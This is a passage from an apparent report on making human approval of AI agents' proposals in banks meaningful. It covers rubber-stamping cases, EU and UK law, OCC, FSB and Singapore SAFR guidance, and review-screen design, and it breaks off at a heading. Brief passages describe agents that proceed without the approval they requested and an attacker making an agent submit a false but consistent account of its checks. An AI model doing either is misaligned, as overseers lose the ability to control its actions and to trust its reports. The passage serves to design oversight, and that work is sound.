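| 10% | 30% | 14.4% | 11.0% |
| 20% | 30% | 21.3% | 20.2% |
| 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

With a blind spot of 20%, the third reviewer catches about one more error in every hundred. A bank that measured each reviewer separately would find that each caught 70% of errors, whichever row of the table applied to the bank, and it might assume that the first row did.

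If transcription software mishears a house number, three reviewers who check the number against the same transcript will all approve it, because the transcript contains the error.

Reviewers may also check less carefully because they know others are checking too. The first may assume that the second will check properly, and the second that the first already has. None of the four cases measures this effect, although the Wells Fargo notaries are close to an extreme example, since they certified something they hadn't seen. Suppose a reviewer working alone catches 70% of errors. If having two colleagues lowers each reviewer's rate to below about 33%, the three together miss more errors than one would have missed alone, even if they share no blind spot.

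Extra reviewers also take time that a bank could use for one better check. In the earlier example of 300 proposals a day, one careful check of each proposal took 15 hours and caught an average of 5.4 of the six mistakes. Six reviewers who each skim all 300 and catch 20% of the mistakes also take 15 hours in total, but together they catch an average of only 4.4, even if they are fully independent.

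### What maker-checker is good for

Maker-checker works best against fraud. An employee who wants to send the bank's money to himself needs the checker to join in or be careless, and most colleagues won't join in. The checker can catch this fraud with the same information the maker has, because a payment to the employee's own account looks wrong to anyone who examines it.

When the maker has made an honest mistake rather than acted dishonestly, the checker helps only if he knows something the maker doesn't or looks at something the maker didn't. In the Revlon case, the checker was also the manager who had ordered the payment, so he began with the same understanding of it as the maker. In two of the other cases, the person who found the error was looking at a different figure. For the $81 trillion error, it was the bank's account balances, and for the share basket, it was the desk's market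 exposure.

A second approver is still useful. People often mistype amounts or pick the wrong customer, and a colleague who has the original request will catch many of these slips. For these errors, the shared blind spot may be small, and the first row of the table may be close to correct.

A checker also has to be able to delay the work. The Wells Fargo manager showed that her staff could verify affidavits, but only at a pace her employer wouldn't accept. Adding another signature to each document would have increased the backlog, even if it made the file look better.

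### When the maker is an AI

Stephan's 14 staff could prepare only so many documents in a day, which limited how many the robo-signers had to sign. An AI can prepare a proposal for every call. Drafting then takes much less work, but checking takes as much as before, so approvers will probably feel more pressure to spend only 18 seconds on each item.

The damage from a wrongly approved action also depends on how fast it is carried out. The trader's mistake cost $48 million, and part of the reason it didn't cost far more is that the trading software was designed to sell slowly. It split each order into small pieces and spread them over the day. Orders worth $189 billion had reached the software, but less than 1% of that had been sold when the trader cancelled after 14 minutes. An email with a false promise goes out at once, and an agent that updates records could work through a whole list of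 customers in those 14 minutes. The FCA says that speed and complexity in trading can turn a manageable error into a significant one.

AI proposals also come with better explanations. Citigroup's back-up screen showed the checker an implausible number with no explanation. An AI that misfiles the $240 dispute as a general enquiry may add a clear sentence about why the customer called, in the same confident tone it uses when it is right. A human maker who is unsure about a category might hesitate or ask the checker, but the AI's draft may show no sign of doubt, which increases the risk of automation bias.

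The largest difference is probably that an AI system can repeat one mistake across every case it handles. Suppose 50 employees handle 1,000 card disputes a month, and one employee misunderstands the categories. About 20 disputes go to the wrong team. If one AI system handles all 1,000 and makes the same mistake, it can send every one of them to the wrong team. Reviewers may then get used to the mistake. After seeing 40 disputes filed as general enquiries, a new reviewer could reasonably conclude that the bank files them that way.

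A mistake that an AI repeats can be easier to correct than many different human mistakes, which the bank has to find one by one. If an AI makes the same mistake in 1,000 customers' disputes, a single reviewer who recognises it can protect them all by reporting the pattern. The bank can then correct the AI's instructions and search its records for every dispute filed the same way, including those that reviewers have already approved. If the reviewer corrects only the ticket in front of him, the other 999 customers still depend on whoever reviews theirs.

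## When do the law and bank supervisors count a human review as real?

Jeffrey Stephan testified that he hadn't read the affidavits he signed, which undermined them as sworn evidence. Similarly, if an employee approves an automated system's decision without really considering it, European courts and regulators may treat the system as having decided alone, which gives the customer extra rights. Bank supervisors have also begun to describe what a real review requires, though mostly in documents that don't bind banks.

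### Decisions made "solely" by a machine

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal effects for a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

A bank may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the customer, if a law authorises it, or if the customer explicitly consents. When the bank relies on a contract or consent, it must let the customer give her side, contest the decision and have a person intervene.

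In guidelines revised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities said that a company can't avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The article covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a bank might argue that its decisions are exempt because an employee clicks "approve" on each one. Under the guidelines, that employee doesn't count if they routinely apply the system's result without any real influence over it. The review must be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

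A review screen with no link to the recording of the call would fail on the last point.

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied Article 22 to Uber, which had deactivated the accounts of drivers it suspected of fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that Uber hadn't shown their involvement to be much more than symbolic, and treated the decisions as solely automated. A bank in the same position would need evidence of what its reviewers looked at and whether they could disagree, not just a log of who clicked "approve".

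### When a score is already the decision

SCHUFA, a German company, scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied unfavourable information about her. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score, and it told her the score and outlined the method but kept the details secret. On a narrow reading of Article 22, SCHUFA had made no decision about her, because the lender chose whether to lend.

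The EU's Court of Justice rejected that reading in December 2023, in case C-634/21. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to a refusal.

The Court of Justice also wanted to close a gap in the customer's protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, she could demand an explanation from the lender, which didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA knew, but wouldn't have had to give her the explanation required for Article 22 decisions.

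This reasoning could also apply to an AI that recommends how to resolve card disputes. If employees follow its recommendations to refuse customers' claims 97% of the time, the recommendation starts to look like the decision. But, as with the programmers' approval prompts, the rate alone isn't enough to establish that. To show that its employees make the decisions, the bank would need to know what happens in the other 3% of cases.

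The judgment applies less clearly to a bank's own AI than to SCHUFA. When one bank runs the AI and employs the reviewer, the customer has a single company to hold responsible. The "token gesture" test is probably more useful in that case, because it is directly about what the reviewer does.

### Britain puts "meaningful" into the statute

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in the United Kingdom's version of the GDPR. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, a test that previously came from regulators' guidance. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling, which is the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics, such as their reliability or financial situation. The Act doesn't define "meaningful" any further, but it lets the government make regulations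 on what does or doesn't qualify.

The Act also makes solely automated decisions easier to justify. A British bank can now make many significant decisions this way, with stricter limits if it uses sensitive data such as health records. The bank must tell the customer about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and get a human to intervene.

A bank therefore has less reason to pretend that a person decided. If its reviewers have 30 seconds for each case, it may do better to admit that the decision is automated and offer the customer a proper second look by an employee who has more time.

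The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, gives the most direct warning about rubber-stamping. In its AI guidance, it says reviewers should weigh up and interpret a recommendation, consider other relevant factors and have the authority to go against it. If they routinely agree with the AI and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output, their decisions may effectively count as solely automated. The ICO wrote this guidance before the 2025 Act and put it under review when the Act passed, but the Act's wording is close to the guidance.

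### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 22 of the GDPR concerns individual decisions, whereas the EU AI Act regulates how companies design and use AI systems. Article 14 of the Act applies only to systems the Act classes as high-risk, which developers must design so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system.

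Article 14 also requires the developer to enable overseers to "remain aware" that they may rely too much on the system, a tendency it calls automation bias. Awareness alone is a weak remedy, since planted errors still misled the physicians in the Pakistani trial despite their training.

Under Article 26, a company that uses a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. The support requirement could help a reviewer who has the right skills but no time to use them.

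With limited exceptions, the Act bars a company from acting on a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as one that recognises faces in a crowd, until at least two people have separately verified it. Separate verification reduces the risk that one reviewer copies the other, but it wouldn't help much against a shared misunderstanding like the one in the Revlon case.

Most banks will encounter these duties through credit scoring. The Act treats AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except when it is used to detect financial fraud. The EU has postponed the duties for such systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Article 22 of the GDPR still applies to automated lending decisions.

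### Do the three proposals fall under these laws?

If the phone call had happened at a bank in Frankfurt, none of its three proposals would clearly have triggered Article 22 or Article 14. The last two rows of the table show decisions that come closer to triggering them.

| What the AI does | Is it significant enough for Article 22? | Is it high-risk under the AI Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the house number to 481 | Very unlikely | No |
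| Emails a promise to refund a fee | Unlikely | No |
| Files the dispute as a general enquiry | Arguable if her money is delayed for long | No |
| Refuses to return the disputed payment | Probably | No |
| Refuses a loan because of a credit score | Yes | Yes, with duties from 2 December 2027 |

The address update records a fact about the customer without deciding anything about her rights. The promise in the email is in her favour and involves only a small amount. The misfiled ticket is the hardest case of the three, because it could leave her without her money for weeks. But a court might well treat the ticket as an administrative step and the eventual answer to her dispute as the decision.

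The strongest legal tests of human review therefore protect a loan applicant much better than a customer whose bank card goes to a stranger. But another part of the GDPR, Article 5, covers the wrong address. It requires the bank to keep personal data accurate and take every reasonable step to correct mistakes without delay. This duty applies whether an employee or an AI entered the number. If the bank claimed that its approval step was a reasonable precaution, a regulator could ask how often reviewers listened to the recording.

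A bank statement sent to 481 could also be a personal data breach. Even if an employee had approved the address, the bank would have to notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless it was unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk.

The American bank in the original example has similar obligations, including the Regulation E deadlines and the address-change rule, that apply no matter who prepared the proposal. But no general US federal law matches Article 22. The most detailed American material on human review comes from bank supervisors.

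### What American examiners may look for

In April 2026, the OCC replaced its guidance on model risk, the risk that a bank relies on a model that is wrong or misused. The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". In its bulletin, the OCC (2026) said that the banking agencies planned to request information on how banks use both.

Tolomia (2026), citing Reuters, reported that the OCC and the Federal Reserve had made AI a standing topic in routine examinations. The agencies were mainly gathering facts and hadn't required particular practices.

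The OCC gave more detail on 4 November in *Super Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin introducing a framework for its examiners. "Super intelligence" is the federal government's new term for artificial intelligence, so the framework covers ordinary products banks already use. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) explains that the framework applies to national banks, federal savings associations, and federal branches and agencies of foreign banks. State bank supervisors had published their own framework in September, according to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026).

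The OCC (2026) framework ties the strength of a bank's controls to the harm an AI could do rather than to how advanced it is. A simple agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that, under the OCC's framework, a reviewer may need the expertise, information, capacity and authority to reject, change, pause or halt an action. The framework also says that high-volume approvals may undermine oversight, and so may monitoring that leaves people too little time to intervene.

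For the $240 dispute, expertise means knowing which team handles unauthorised payments, and information means access to what the customer said. The employee with 300 proposals and half a day to review them lacks capacity. The Wells Fargo manager lacked authority when her superiors stopped her staff from verifying affidavits.

National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"* says that a reviewer "must" have these four things, and that an approval that amounts to little more than clicking a button won't necessarily provide meaningful oversight. The law firm Greenberg Traurig says that a reviewer "may" need them. "May" is more accurate, because the framework creates no new requirements and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it.

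The OCC discloses in a footnote that it prepared the framework with the help of AI, and that a human reviewed, edited and approved it. An examiner who found the same note in a bank's files would still have to ask what the human had checked.

### Where an email or a record change fits

Examiners can use the framework to place each use of AI in one of four risk tiers. According to Steptoe, the relevant factors are the consequences of a decision, whether the bank can reverse it, its impact on customers or finances, the system's autonomy, the sensitivity of the data, how well the bank can explain the output, and where the system came from.

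The OCC's examples put "agent-initiated customer communications" in Tier 2, the second highest, along with AI-assisted loan underwriting, according to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026). That is a much more cautious view of messages than the British survey suggests firms take, since they were far more willing to let agents send messages than initiate payments.

The follow-up email may not belong in this category. An employee who reads the draft and presses "send" arguably initiates the communication, but if the email goes out after an hour unless he stops it, the agent does. The same draft could therefore call for closer scrutiny only because the bank chose a different timeout rule.

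The OCC also singles out AI mistakes about fees, interest rates, account status and policies, a description that fits the promised refund well. Legal 500 reports that the OCC suggests limiting what an AI may tell customers, verifying higher-impact statements and correcting mistakes promptly. After an AI has acted wrongly, a bank may identify everyone affected, assess the harm to each person and have someone independently verify that it has put things right.

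Address updates are harder to assign to a tier. Steptoe advises banks to give particular attention to AI that modifies customer accounts or communicates directly with customers, but a bank could easily put address updates in a low tier because they look reversible.

### The Financial Stability Board and the reviewer's incentives

In June 2026, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, draft advice for all types of financial institution. The FSB writes that meaningful oversight requires people with enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene, and contrasts this with "tick-the-box" compliance.

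The OCC's list of four omits the reviewer's incentives, which can undermine everything on it. A reviewer may have the recording, the expertise, enough time and permission to reject a proposal, but still approve it if his bonus depends on how many he clears per hour. The FSB suggests performance measures that reward good oversight decisions. It also recommends tracking when people override the AI and using the results to improve both the AI and the review process.

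The draft includes specific advice about agents:

- Banks should define which actions an agent may not take and which need human approval, such as high-risk actions or steps outside its original scope.
- Transactions above a certain value may need human approval or authorisation from two people, especially if they involve customers' money.
- Banks should look for patterns in how people review, including reviewers who consistently approve recommendations without changing them.

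The last item sensibly treats rubber-stamping as something to investigate, because a high approval rate is ambiguous. The FSB also advises investigating overrides that suggest a widespread problem with the agent, so a reviewer who rejects many actions would attract attention too.

This advice doesn't fully cover record updates and emails. An approval rule based on transaction value would catch a large payment but miss the wrong house number, which has no dollar value. The bank would have to define that risk another way, for example by treating as sensitive any field that controls where cards or notices go.

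The FSB published its final version on 15 October. According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, the FSB strengthened its advice on agents after comments on the draft. It now advises firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, and regards more intensive oversight as critical in higher-risk uses.

The FSB also dropped a suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees". PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes the replacement text, which warns that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. A checker who thinks of the AI as a junior colleague may forget that it can be wrong without any sign of uncertainty in its output.

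### Britain, Singapore and the European Banking Authority

The FCA published examples of good practice in the use of AI on 19 October 2026. Such examples can show firms how to meet their existing duties, but they aren't rules. The FCA's Consumer Duty is binding, and it requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and avoid causing them foreseeable harm. If a British bank's own tests showed that its reviewers missed most wrong addresses, the bank would struggle to argue that a misdirected card was unforeseeable.

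In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk management that include human oversight among the controls firms should apply. Its guidelines don't have the force of law, and departing from them is not an offence. But the authority can consider a firm's conduct when it assesses how risky the firm is, so ignoring the guidelines can still count against a bank.

The European Banking Authority, which helps national supervisors apply EU banking rules consistently, compared those rules with the AI Act in November 2025. It found no significant contradictions and saw no immediate need for new guidelines. The comparison focused on credit scoring, where the AI Act imposes its high-risk duties on banks, so it offers little help with other AI actions, such as updating a record or handling a ticket.

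### Which texts bind a bank?

| Text | Where it applies | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Significant, solely automated decisions about people | Yes |
| Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | The same kind of decision under UK law | Yes |
| ICO guidance on AI | How the ICO interprets UK data protection law | No, but the law it explains does |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk systems, including credit scoring | Yes, for credit scoring from 2 December 2027 |
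| OCC model-risk guidance | Models other than generative and agentic AI | No |
| OCC framework for examiners | Mainly generative and agentic AI at the banks it supervises | No |
| FSB sound practices | Financial institutions of all types | No |
| Singapore's AI risk guidelines | Financial institutions in Singapore | No, but they can affect a firm's risk assessment |

The advisory texts are stronger than the "no" entries can make them look. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework sets no enforceable standards but shows what examiners may consider. If examiners find a poor approval step, they can use the OCC's existing powers. The OCC fined Citibank in 2020 without needing a rule about any particular software.

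The false refund promise could also break existing consumer law. Steptoe warns that AI errors may fall under US bans on unfair, deceptive or abusive practices. The bank would then be judged on what it told the customer, so proof that an employee had clicked "approve" might not help much.

### Does silence count as approval?

None of the three European and British laws has a specific rule for what happens when a reviewer misses a deadline, or for a review screen with "accept" already ticked. The FSB's June draft doesn't address either in its advice on human oversight. Greenberg Traurig's and Morrison Foerster's accounts of the OCC's points on human review cover the reviewer's position, workload and time to intervene, but mention no rule for missed deadlines.

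Under the EU's GDPR, silence, inactivity and pre-ticked boxes don't count as a customer's consent to the use of personal data. In Planet49 (2019), the EU Court of Justice applied the same principle to a pre-ticked box for website cookies. No equivalent rule covers an employee who approves an AI's proposal, so a bank may preselect "accept" for its reviewer, though it couldn't preselect consent for its customer.

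The general tests still settle the clearest case, in which the system carries out a proposal that nobody opened. No person took part in that decision, and calling the employee a reviewer wouldn't change that under Article 22, assuming the decision was significant enough for the article to apply.

The OCC's definitions lead to a similar result. Morrison Foerster reports that under them, even human-on-the-loop requires active monitoring, with the authority and practical ability to intervene. An employee who has gone home while the timer runs is neither approving the action nor monitoring it. Under the looser definition of human-on-the-loop in the FSB's draft, a person may intervene periodically or only when necessary. Send-unless-rejected could more easily meet that definition, provided someone would notice when intervention was needed.

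A preselected "accept" is less clear-cut. A reviewer who compares the address with the recording before submitting the screen has done a real review, even though the box was already ticked. But the submission alone doesn't prove that the reviewer made the comparison, and under the ICO's guidance a bank whose reviewers routinely agree with the AI should be able to show that they assessed its output.

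Opt-in approval doesn't guarantee a real review either. The Wells Fargo signers actively approved every affidavit.

The FSB's approval triggers leave a similar gap, because they determine when an agent must ask for approval but not what it does if nobody answers. By default, an agent in HiveMQ's "supervised" category asks for approval and then goes ahead without it. A bank that writes "must seek human approval" into its policy should therefore add that the agent must receive that approval.

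## What does an approval step need in order to work?

If an agent must receive approval before it acts, a proposal that nobody opens no longer takes effect, but an employee can still approve one without checking it. To catch the mistakes this lets through, a bank has to give its reviewers fewer proposals and make each one easy to compare with what the customer said.

### Which actions should wait for a person?

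Sending every action to a person leads to rubber-stamping, according to *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) guide for companies that build agents. AWS recommends letting agents read data without approval, requiring one reviewer for low-risk changes to data, and requiring stricter approval, possibly by several people, for financial transactions, deletions and messages to outsiders.

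AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* sorts actions into three tiers by impact and reversibility. Low-risk, reversible actions run without approval. Medium-risk actions do too, but the operator knows about them. High-risk or irreversible actions wait for approval. This doesn't quite agree with the security guide, which requires a reviewer for saving an internal note about a phone call because it changes data. Under the three tiers, that low-risk change can run without approval.

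JPMorgan Chase has asked the FSB to let firms match the controls on AI agents to the risk of each use. There is a good argument for this flexibility, although a large bank would naturally prefer it.

In the earlier queue of 300 proposals a day, six are wrong. Suppose 50 of the 300 could do serious harm, and one of the six mistakes is among those 50. If a reviewer skims every proposal for 30 seconds, he spends 2.5 hours and catches 1.2 mistakes on average, with a 20% chance of catching the serious one. If he instead spends three minutes on each of the 50 and lets the other 250 through unchecked, he still spends 2.5 hours but has a 90% chance of catching the serious mistake, though the other five take effect.

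He catches fewer mistakes in total, but the change is worth making if a serious mistake does at least 1.4 times as much harm as an ordinary one. Sending a bank card to a stranger is easily that much more harmful than mislabelling a note. A manager who only counts the mistakes caught would still think the review had got worse.

Banks have to sort actions by the field they change, because "update a customer record" can mean editing a note or changing a postal address. Changes to any field that controls where cards, statements and warnings go should wait for approval.

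AWS advises against letting a language model decide which actions need approval if it reads the same material as the agent. A fraudster could describe his request in an email as a routine update, and the model might classify it as one. A fixed rule that a person must approve every change of postal address applies whatever the email contains. AWS also accepts standing approvals for routine operations, but only for a specific command or resource. It warns against approving all future operations of a given type, which is roughly what an "always allow" button does.

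The Financial Stability Board's June draft suggests restricting agents' direct access to payment systems, so that a person has to carry out the transaction.

### How Singapore's SAFR framework routes an action

In July 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore published SAFR (Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime), a framework it developed with financial and technology firms. SAFR puts a checkpoint between every decision an agent makes and its execution, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026). SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation.

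Under SAFR, an agent must submit a record of the proposed action, the reasons for it and the supporting evidence before it acts. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* explains that software then checks the agent's identity against a register and compares the action with the institution's rules. According to Fintech News Singapore, the software can reject the action, execute it, send it to a person, or let it proceed but flag it for monitoring. The last outcome, called "observe", is human-on-the-loop at best, because the action takes effect before anyone looks at it.

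Boksic (2026), in *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle*, lists five factors that affect the choice: reversibility, the money involved, the severity of the impact on the customer, regulatory sensitivity, and whether the action is new or unusual. (Boksic was writing for Treblle, which sells monitoring software.)

It would be safer for a bank to send an action to a person if the action scores high on any one of the five factors than to average them. The customer's change of address involves no money and looks routine, so a bank that averaged the factors might let it run without human approval. But a wrong address can have a severe impact on her, and US rules restrict what a bank may do when a card request follows a change of address.

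The SAFR paper also criticises how firms involve people today. Boksic quotes its description of "a notification, an email alert, or a dashboard flag", with no deadline and no audit record. Staff can easily ignore such an alert, and the bank can't show afterwards whether anyone saw it.

A bank can build SAFR into an agent so that the agent produces the record before each action. It can also place a gateway in front of its other systems to intercept what an existing agent sends them. The gateway is probably more practical for an agent bought from a supplier.

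The reviewer needs evidence that doesn't come only from the agent. According to Boksic, the SAFR paper recognises that an attacker could make an agent submit a false but consistent account of its checks. A transcription error can have the same effect. SAFR could send the wrong address to the right employee for review without giving them any way to see that it is wrong.

### An undo period is different from send-unless-rejected

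Consequential actions shouldn't take effect just because nobody answered the approval request in time. AWS recommends passing an unanswered request to a second reviewer or falling back to a safe default, typically blocking the action. Blocking leaves work undone, so AWS also advises companies to monitor how many requests are waiting.

An *undo period* is a delay between approval and execution during which the reviewer can cancel the action. Many email programs have one that lasts a few seconds after the user presses "send".

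With an undo period, the software might send the follow-up email ten minutes after an employee approves it. Under send-unless-rejected, it could send the email ten minutes after the draft appears, unless someone rejects it. A supplier could describe both as giving a person ten minutes to stop the email. But if the draft appears at 3:00 and the employee is at lunch from 2:55 to 3:30, the email with the undo period stays in the queue because nobody has approved it, while the other one reaches the customer.

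A bank can find out which design it has by asking who approved a particular email before it went out. If the email went out because a timer ran out, the process was send-unless-rejected. The label on a button isn't enough to tell. Microsoft's Data Enrichment, for example, shows an "Undo" button when automatic updating is on, but nobody has approved the changes it undoes.

In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) list interruptibility and human oversight as separate principles for managing agents. They also note that the evidence and practices behind their ten principles vary considerably in maturity.

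There is little direct evidence on undo periods for AI proposals. They should help with slips, such as when a reviewer presses "approve" instead of "reject" or notices the wrong customer's name a second too late. They won't help much if the reviewer never checked the email, because waiting alone gives him no new information. A longer delay is more useful if new information can arrive during it, such as a reply from the customer.

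### What should be on the screen?

A screen that shows the old and new values side by side makes some mistakes obvious, such as a missing flat number or an unrequested change to the customer's email address. It doesn't reveal the wrong house number, because 418 and 481 both differ from the old address.

To check the address, the approver needs the source. Ideally, a button would play the few seconds of the call in which the customer gives the address. The bank's own software should find the clip, because a quotation chosen by the AI could repeat the AI's mistake. A link to the transcript isn't enough, because the transcript may already have the address wrong.

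AWS recommends that a review request include the proposed action, the agent's reasoning, its likely impact and what the agent has done so far. The impact is probably the most neglected of these. "Change address" sounds harmless, so the request should add that the next bank card will go to the new address. The reviewer can then see why he should spend 20 seconds on the recording. In the Revlon case, three people misunderstood the same field, and a warning that gave the amount about to leave the bank might have stopped them.

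The reviewer also needs to decide on each consequential field separately, with no "accept all" button. This works only for a handful of fields. If the bank asks for 20 decisions about one customer, the reviewer is likely to approve them almost automatically, as programmers do with permission prompts.

### Does it help to make people think first?

Doctors have long used checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt themselves before they settle on the first plausible answer. Researchers call these interruptions *cognitive forcing functions*. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of them on people taking advice from an AI.

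The 199 participants looked at photos of meals and, for each one, had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants had no AI, and others saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. The rest used one of three forcing designs: one made them choose before seeing the suggestion and then let them revise their choice, one made them click a button to see it, and one made them wait 30 seconds for it.

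| How people got the advice | Followed the AI when it was wrong | Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Found the right ingredient overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 64% | 8% | 56% |
| With a forcing design | 48% | 27% | 57% |
| No AI | – | 49% | 42% |

The forcing designs reduced reliance on wrong advice by 0.36 standard deviations. But people still followed the AI on nearly half the questions it got wrong, and did much worse on those questions than people without an AI.

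Their overall score hardly changed, so they presumably did slightly worse when the AI was right. The difference may be due to chance, but it could cancel out the benefit of catching more mistakes in a bank's queue, where almost every proposal is correct. This is another reason to use forcing designs only where a mistake would do serious harm.

Participants also rated the forcing designs as more complex than immediate advice (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale), although they didn't like or trust the AI significantly less. A 30-second wait for each proposal would add 2.5 hours to a day of 300 proposals. The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly in their results, so a bank has no obvious reason to choose the one that makes employees wait.

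Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises an experiment in which 373 participants assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on these assessments, particularly among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues had found a similar but weaker pattern. When the AI was wrong, only participants who enjoyed such thinking became significantly better at the whole task, which included choosing the best replacement.

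A newer experiment is closer to a bank reviewer's work. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked 214 people to review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the plans had a planted error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft. One group answered questions about the plan's assumptions. Another considered what would happen if an important step changed. A third did both, and a control group did neither.

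People who examined the assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and those who considered "what if" questions accepted the most. No other difference in how often the groups accepted faulty drafts was significant, so neither exercise clearly beat having no exercise. After the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the assumptions group had less than half the control group's odds of judging a draft correctly (odds ratio 0.45). Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions exercise reduced overreliance most, but these results give a bank little reason to adopt it.

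The exercises didn't significantly increase the overall workload that participants reported. Participants who did both exercises rated them the most helpful but were no more accurate than the control group. A bank therefore can't choose a design by asking its staff which one they find useful.

More encouragingly, 12 interviews showed that people who had barely looked at the source material often went back to it to answer the questions. *AI Watchdog* also cites a study in which people judged information better when an AI phrased its assessment as a question instead of explaining it. Both results support asking specific questions that send the reviewer back to the call, such as "Did anyone offer to refund this fee?"

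### Won't people just click faster?

Anyone who has used office software could object that extra steps teach people to click through them, as Citigroup's trader did with 646 warnings.

The objection is right about steps that a person can complete without knowing anything. Ticking a box labelled "I have checked the recording" takes one second, whether or not the person has checked it. Another box like it would take one more second to tick and catch almost nothing.

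A better approval step requires the reviewer to enter something he can learn only by checking. For the address, the software could hide the AI's house number, play the clip and have him type the number he hears. If he types 418 and the AI has 481, the software shows him the mismatch. He can't finish just by clicking, and he doesn't need to enjoy effortful thinking. He could still copy 481 from the transcript, so the screen should hide the transcript too until he has typed his answer.

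Some evidence suggests that people don't always do the minimum. Ghosh and colleagues required the assumptions group to answer questions about at least one step of each plan, and participants chose to look at several on average. But they were paid volunteers who did five tasks in about an hour, so we can't tell from the experiment what an employee would do with his 200th address of the week.

A bank should therefore add demanding steps sparingly and remove easy ones at the same time. Employees who no longer have to approve internal notes have more patience for house numbers. Combining several exercises on one screen seems unwise, since people who did two exercises in Ghosh and colleagues' experiment gained nothing measurable from the second.

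### Who should check, and who should check again?

The OCC's framework mentions expertise, information, capacity and authority, and a bank can build some of these into the workflow by sending each question to someone who can answer it. The employee who took the call is the best person to confirm what the customer said. He may not know which team handles unauthorised payments, so a question about the ticket's category should go to someone on the disputes team.

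Refusing a proposal should also take no more effort than approving it. If rejecting requires a written explanation and approving doesn't, a busy reviewer has a reason to approve. AWS recommends recording a rationale for every decision, which removes this difference, but reviewers may just write "OK" every time. Having them choose from a short list of reasons for either decision would be quicker and probably more informative.

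Reviewers' authority must include permission to let the queue of proposals grow. The Wells Fargo manager who had her staff verify affidavits lost that permission within days. When proposals accumulate, managers can add reviewers or have the AI propose less. If they tell reviewers to hurry instead, the other parts of the approval step stop working.

A few actions justify the expense of a second reviewer, such as a replacement card requested soon after a change of address. The second reviewer should start from the recording and enter his own answer before he sees the AI's proposal or his colleague's decision, so that he isn't tempted to assume the first reviewer was careful. The software can then compare the answers. In the experiment with meals, people likewise chose before they saw the AI's advice.

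The evidence for independent checking comes mostly from cases such as the $81 trillion error, which an employee caught by looking at a different figure. Working from the source doesn't help if the source is unclear, because two people can both hear "eighteen" when the customer said "eighty".

The customer is the best person to check a change of address, because she knows where she lives. The bank can text her the new address and ask whether it is right. It should use a phone number that has been on file for some time, because a thief who changes an address may change the phone number too. The text should ask her to reply "yes" if the address is right, rather than to reply only if it is wrong, because no reply may mean she hasn't read it. Some customers will reply "yes" without reading the text properly, and an employee will have to call those who don't reply.

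### What should the log keep?

AWS recommends logging who reviewed a proposal, when the request reached them, when they answered, what they decided and whether anyone escalated it. It also recommends saving everything the decision depends on before notifying the reviewer. Otherwise, an auditor who opens the customer's record months later may see newer information than the reviewer had.

SAFR's log would add the agent's original record, the rules the software applied, the reason for the outcome and the time spent at each stage. Nobody can alter earlier entries without leaving a trace.

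For the phone call, the log should also show what was on the screen, what the reviewer changed and whether he played the recording. Actions that ran on a timer should have a separate label. An auditor could then see, for example, that the reviewer approved an address four seconds after it appeared, without playing the recording.

### The phone call, redesigned

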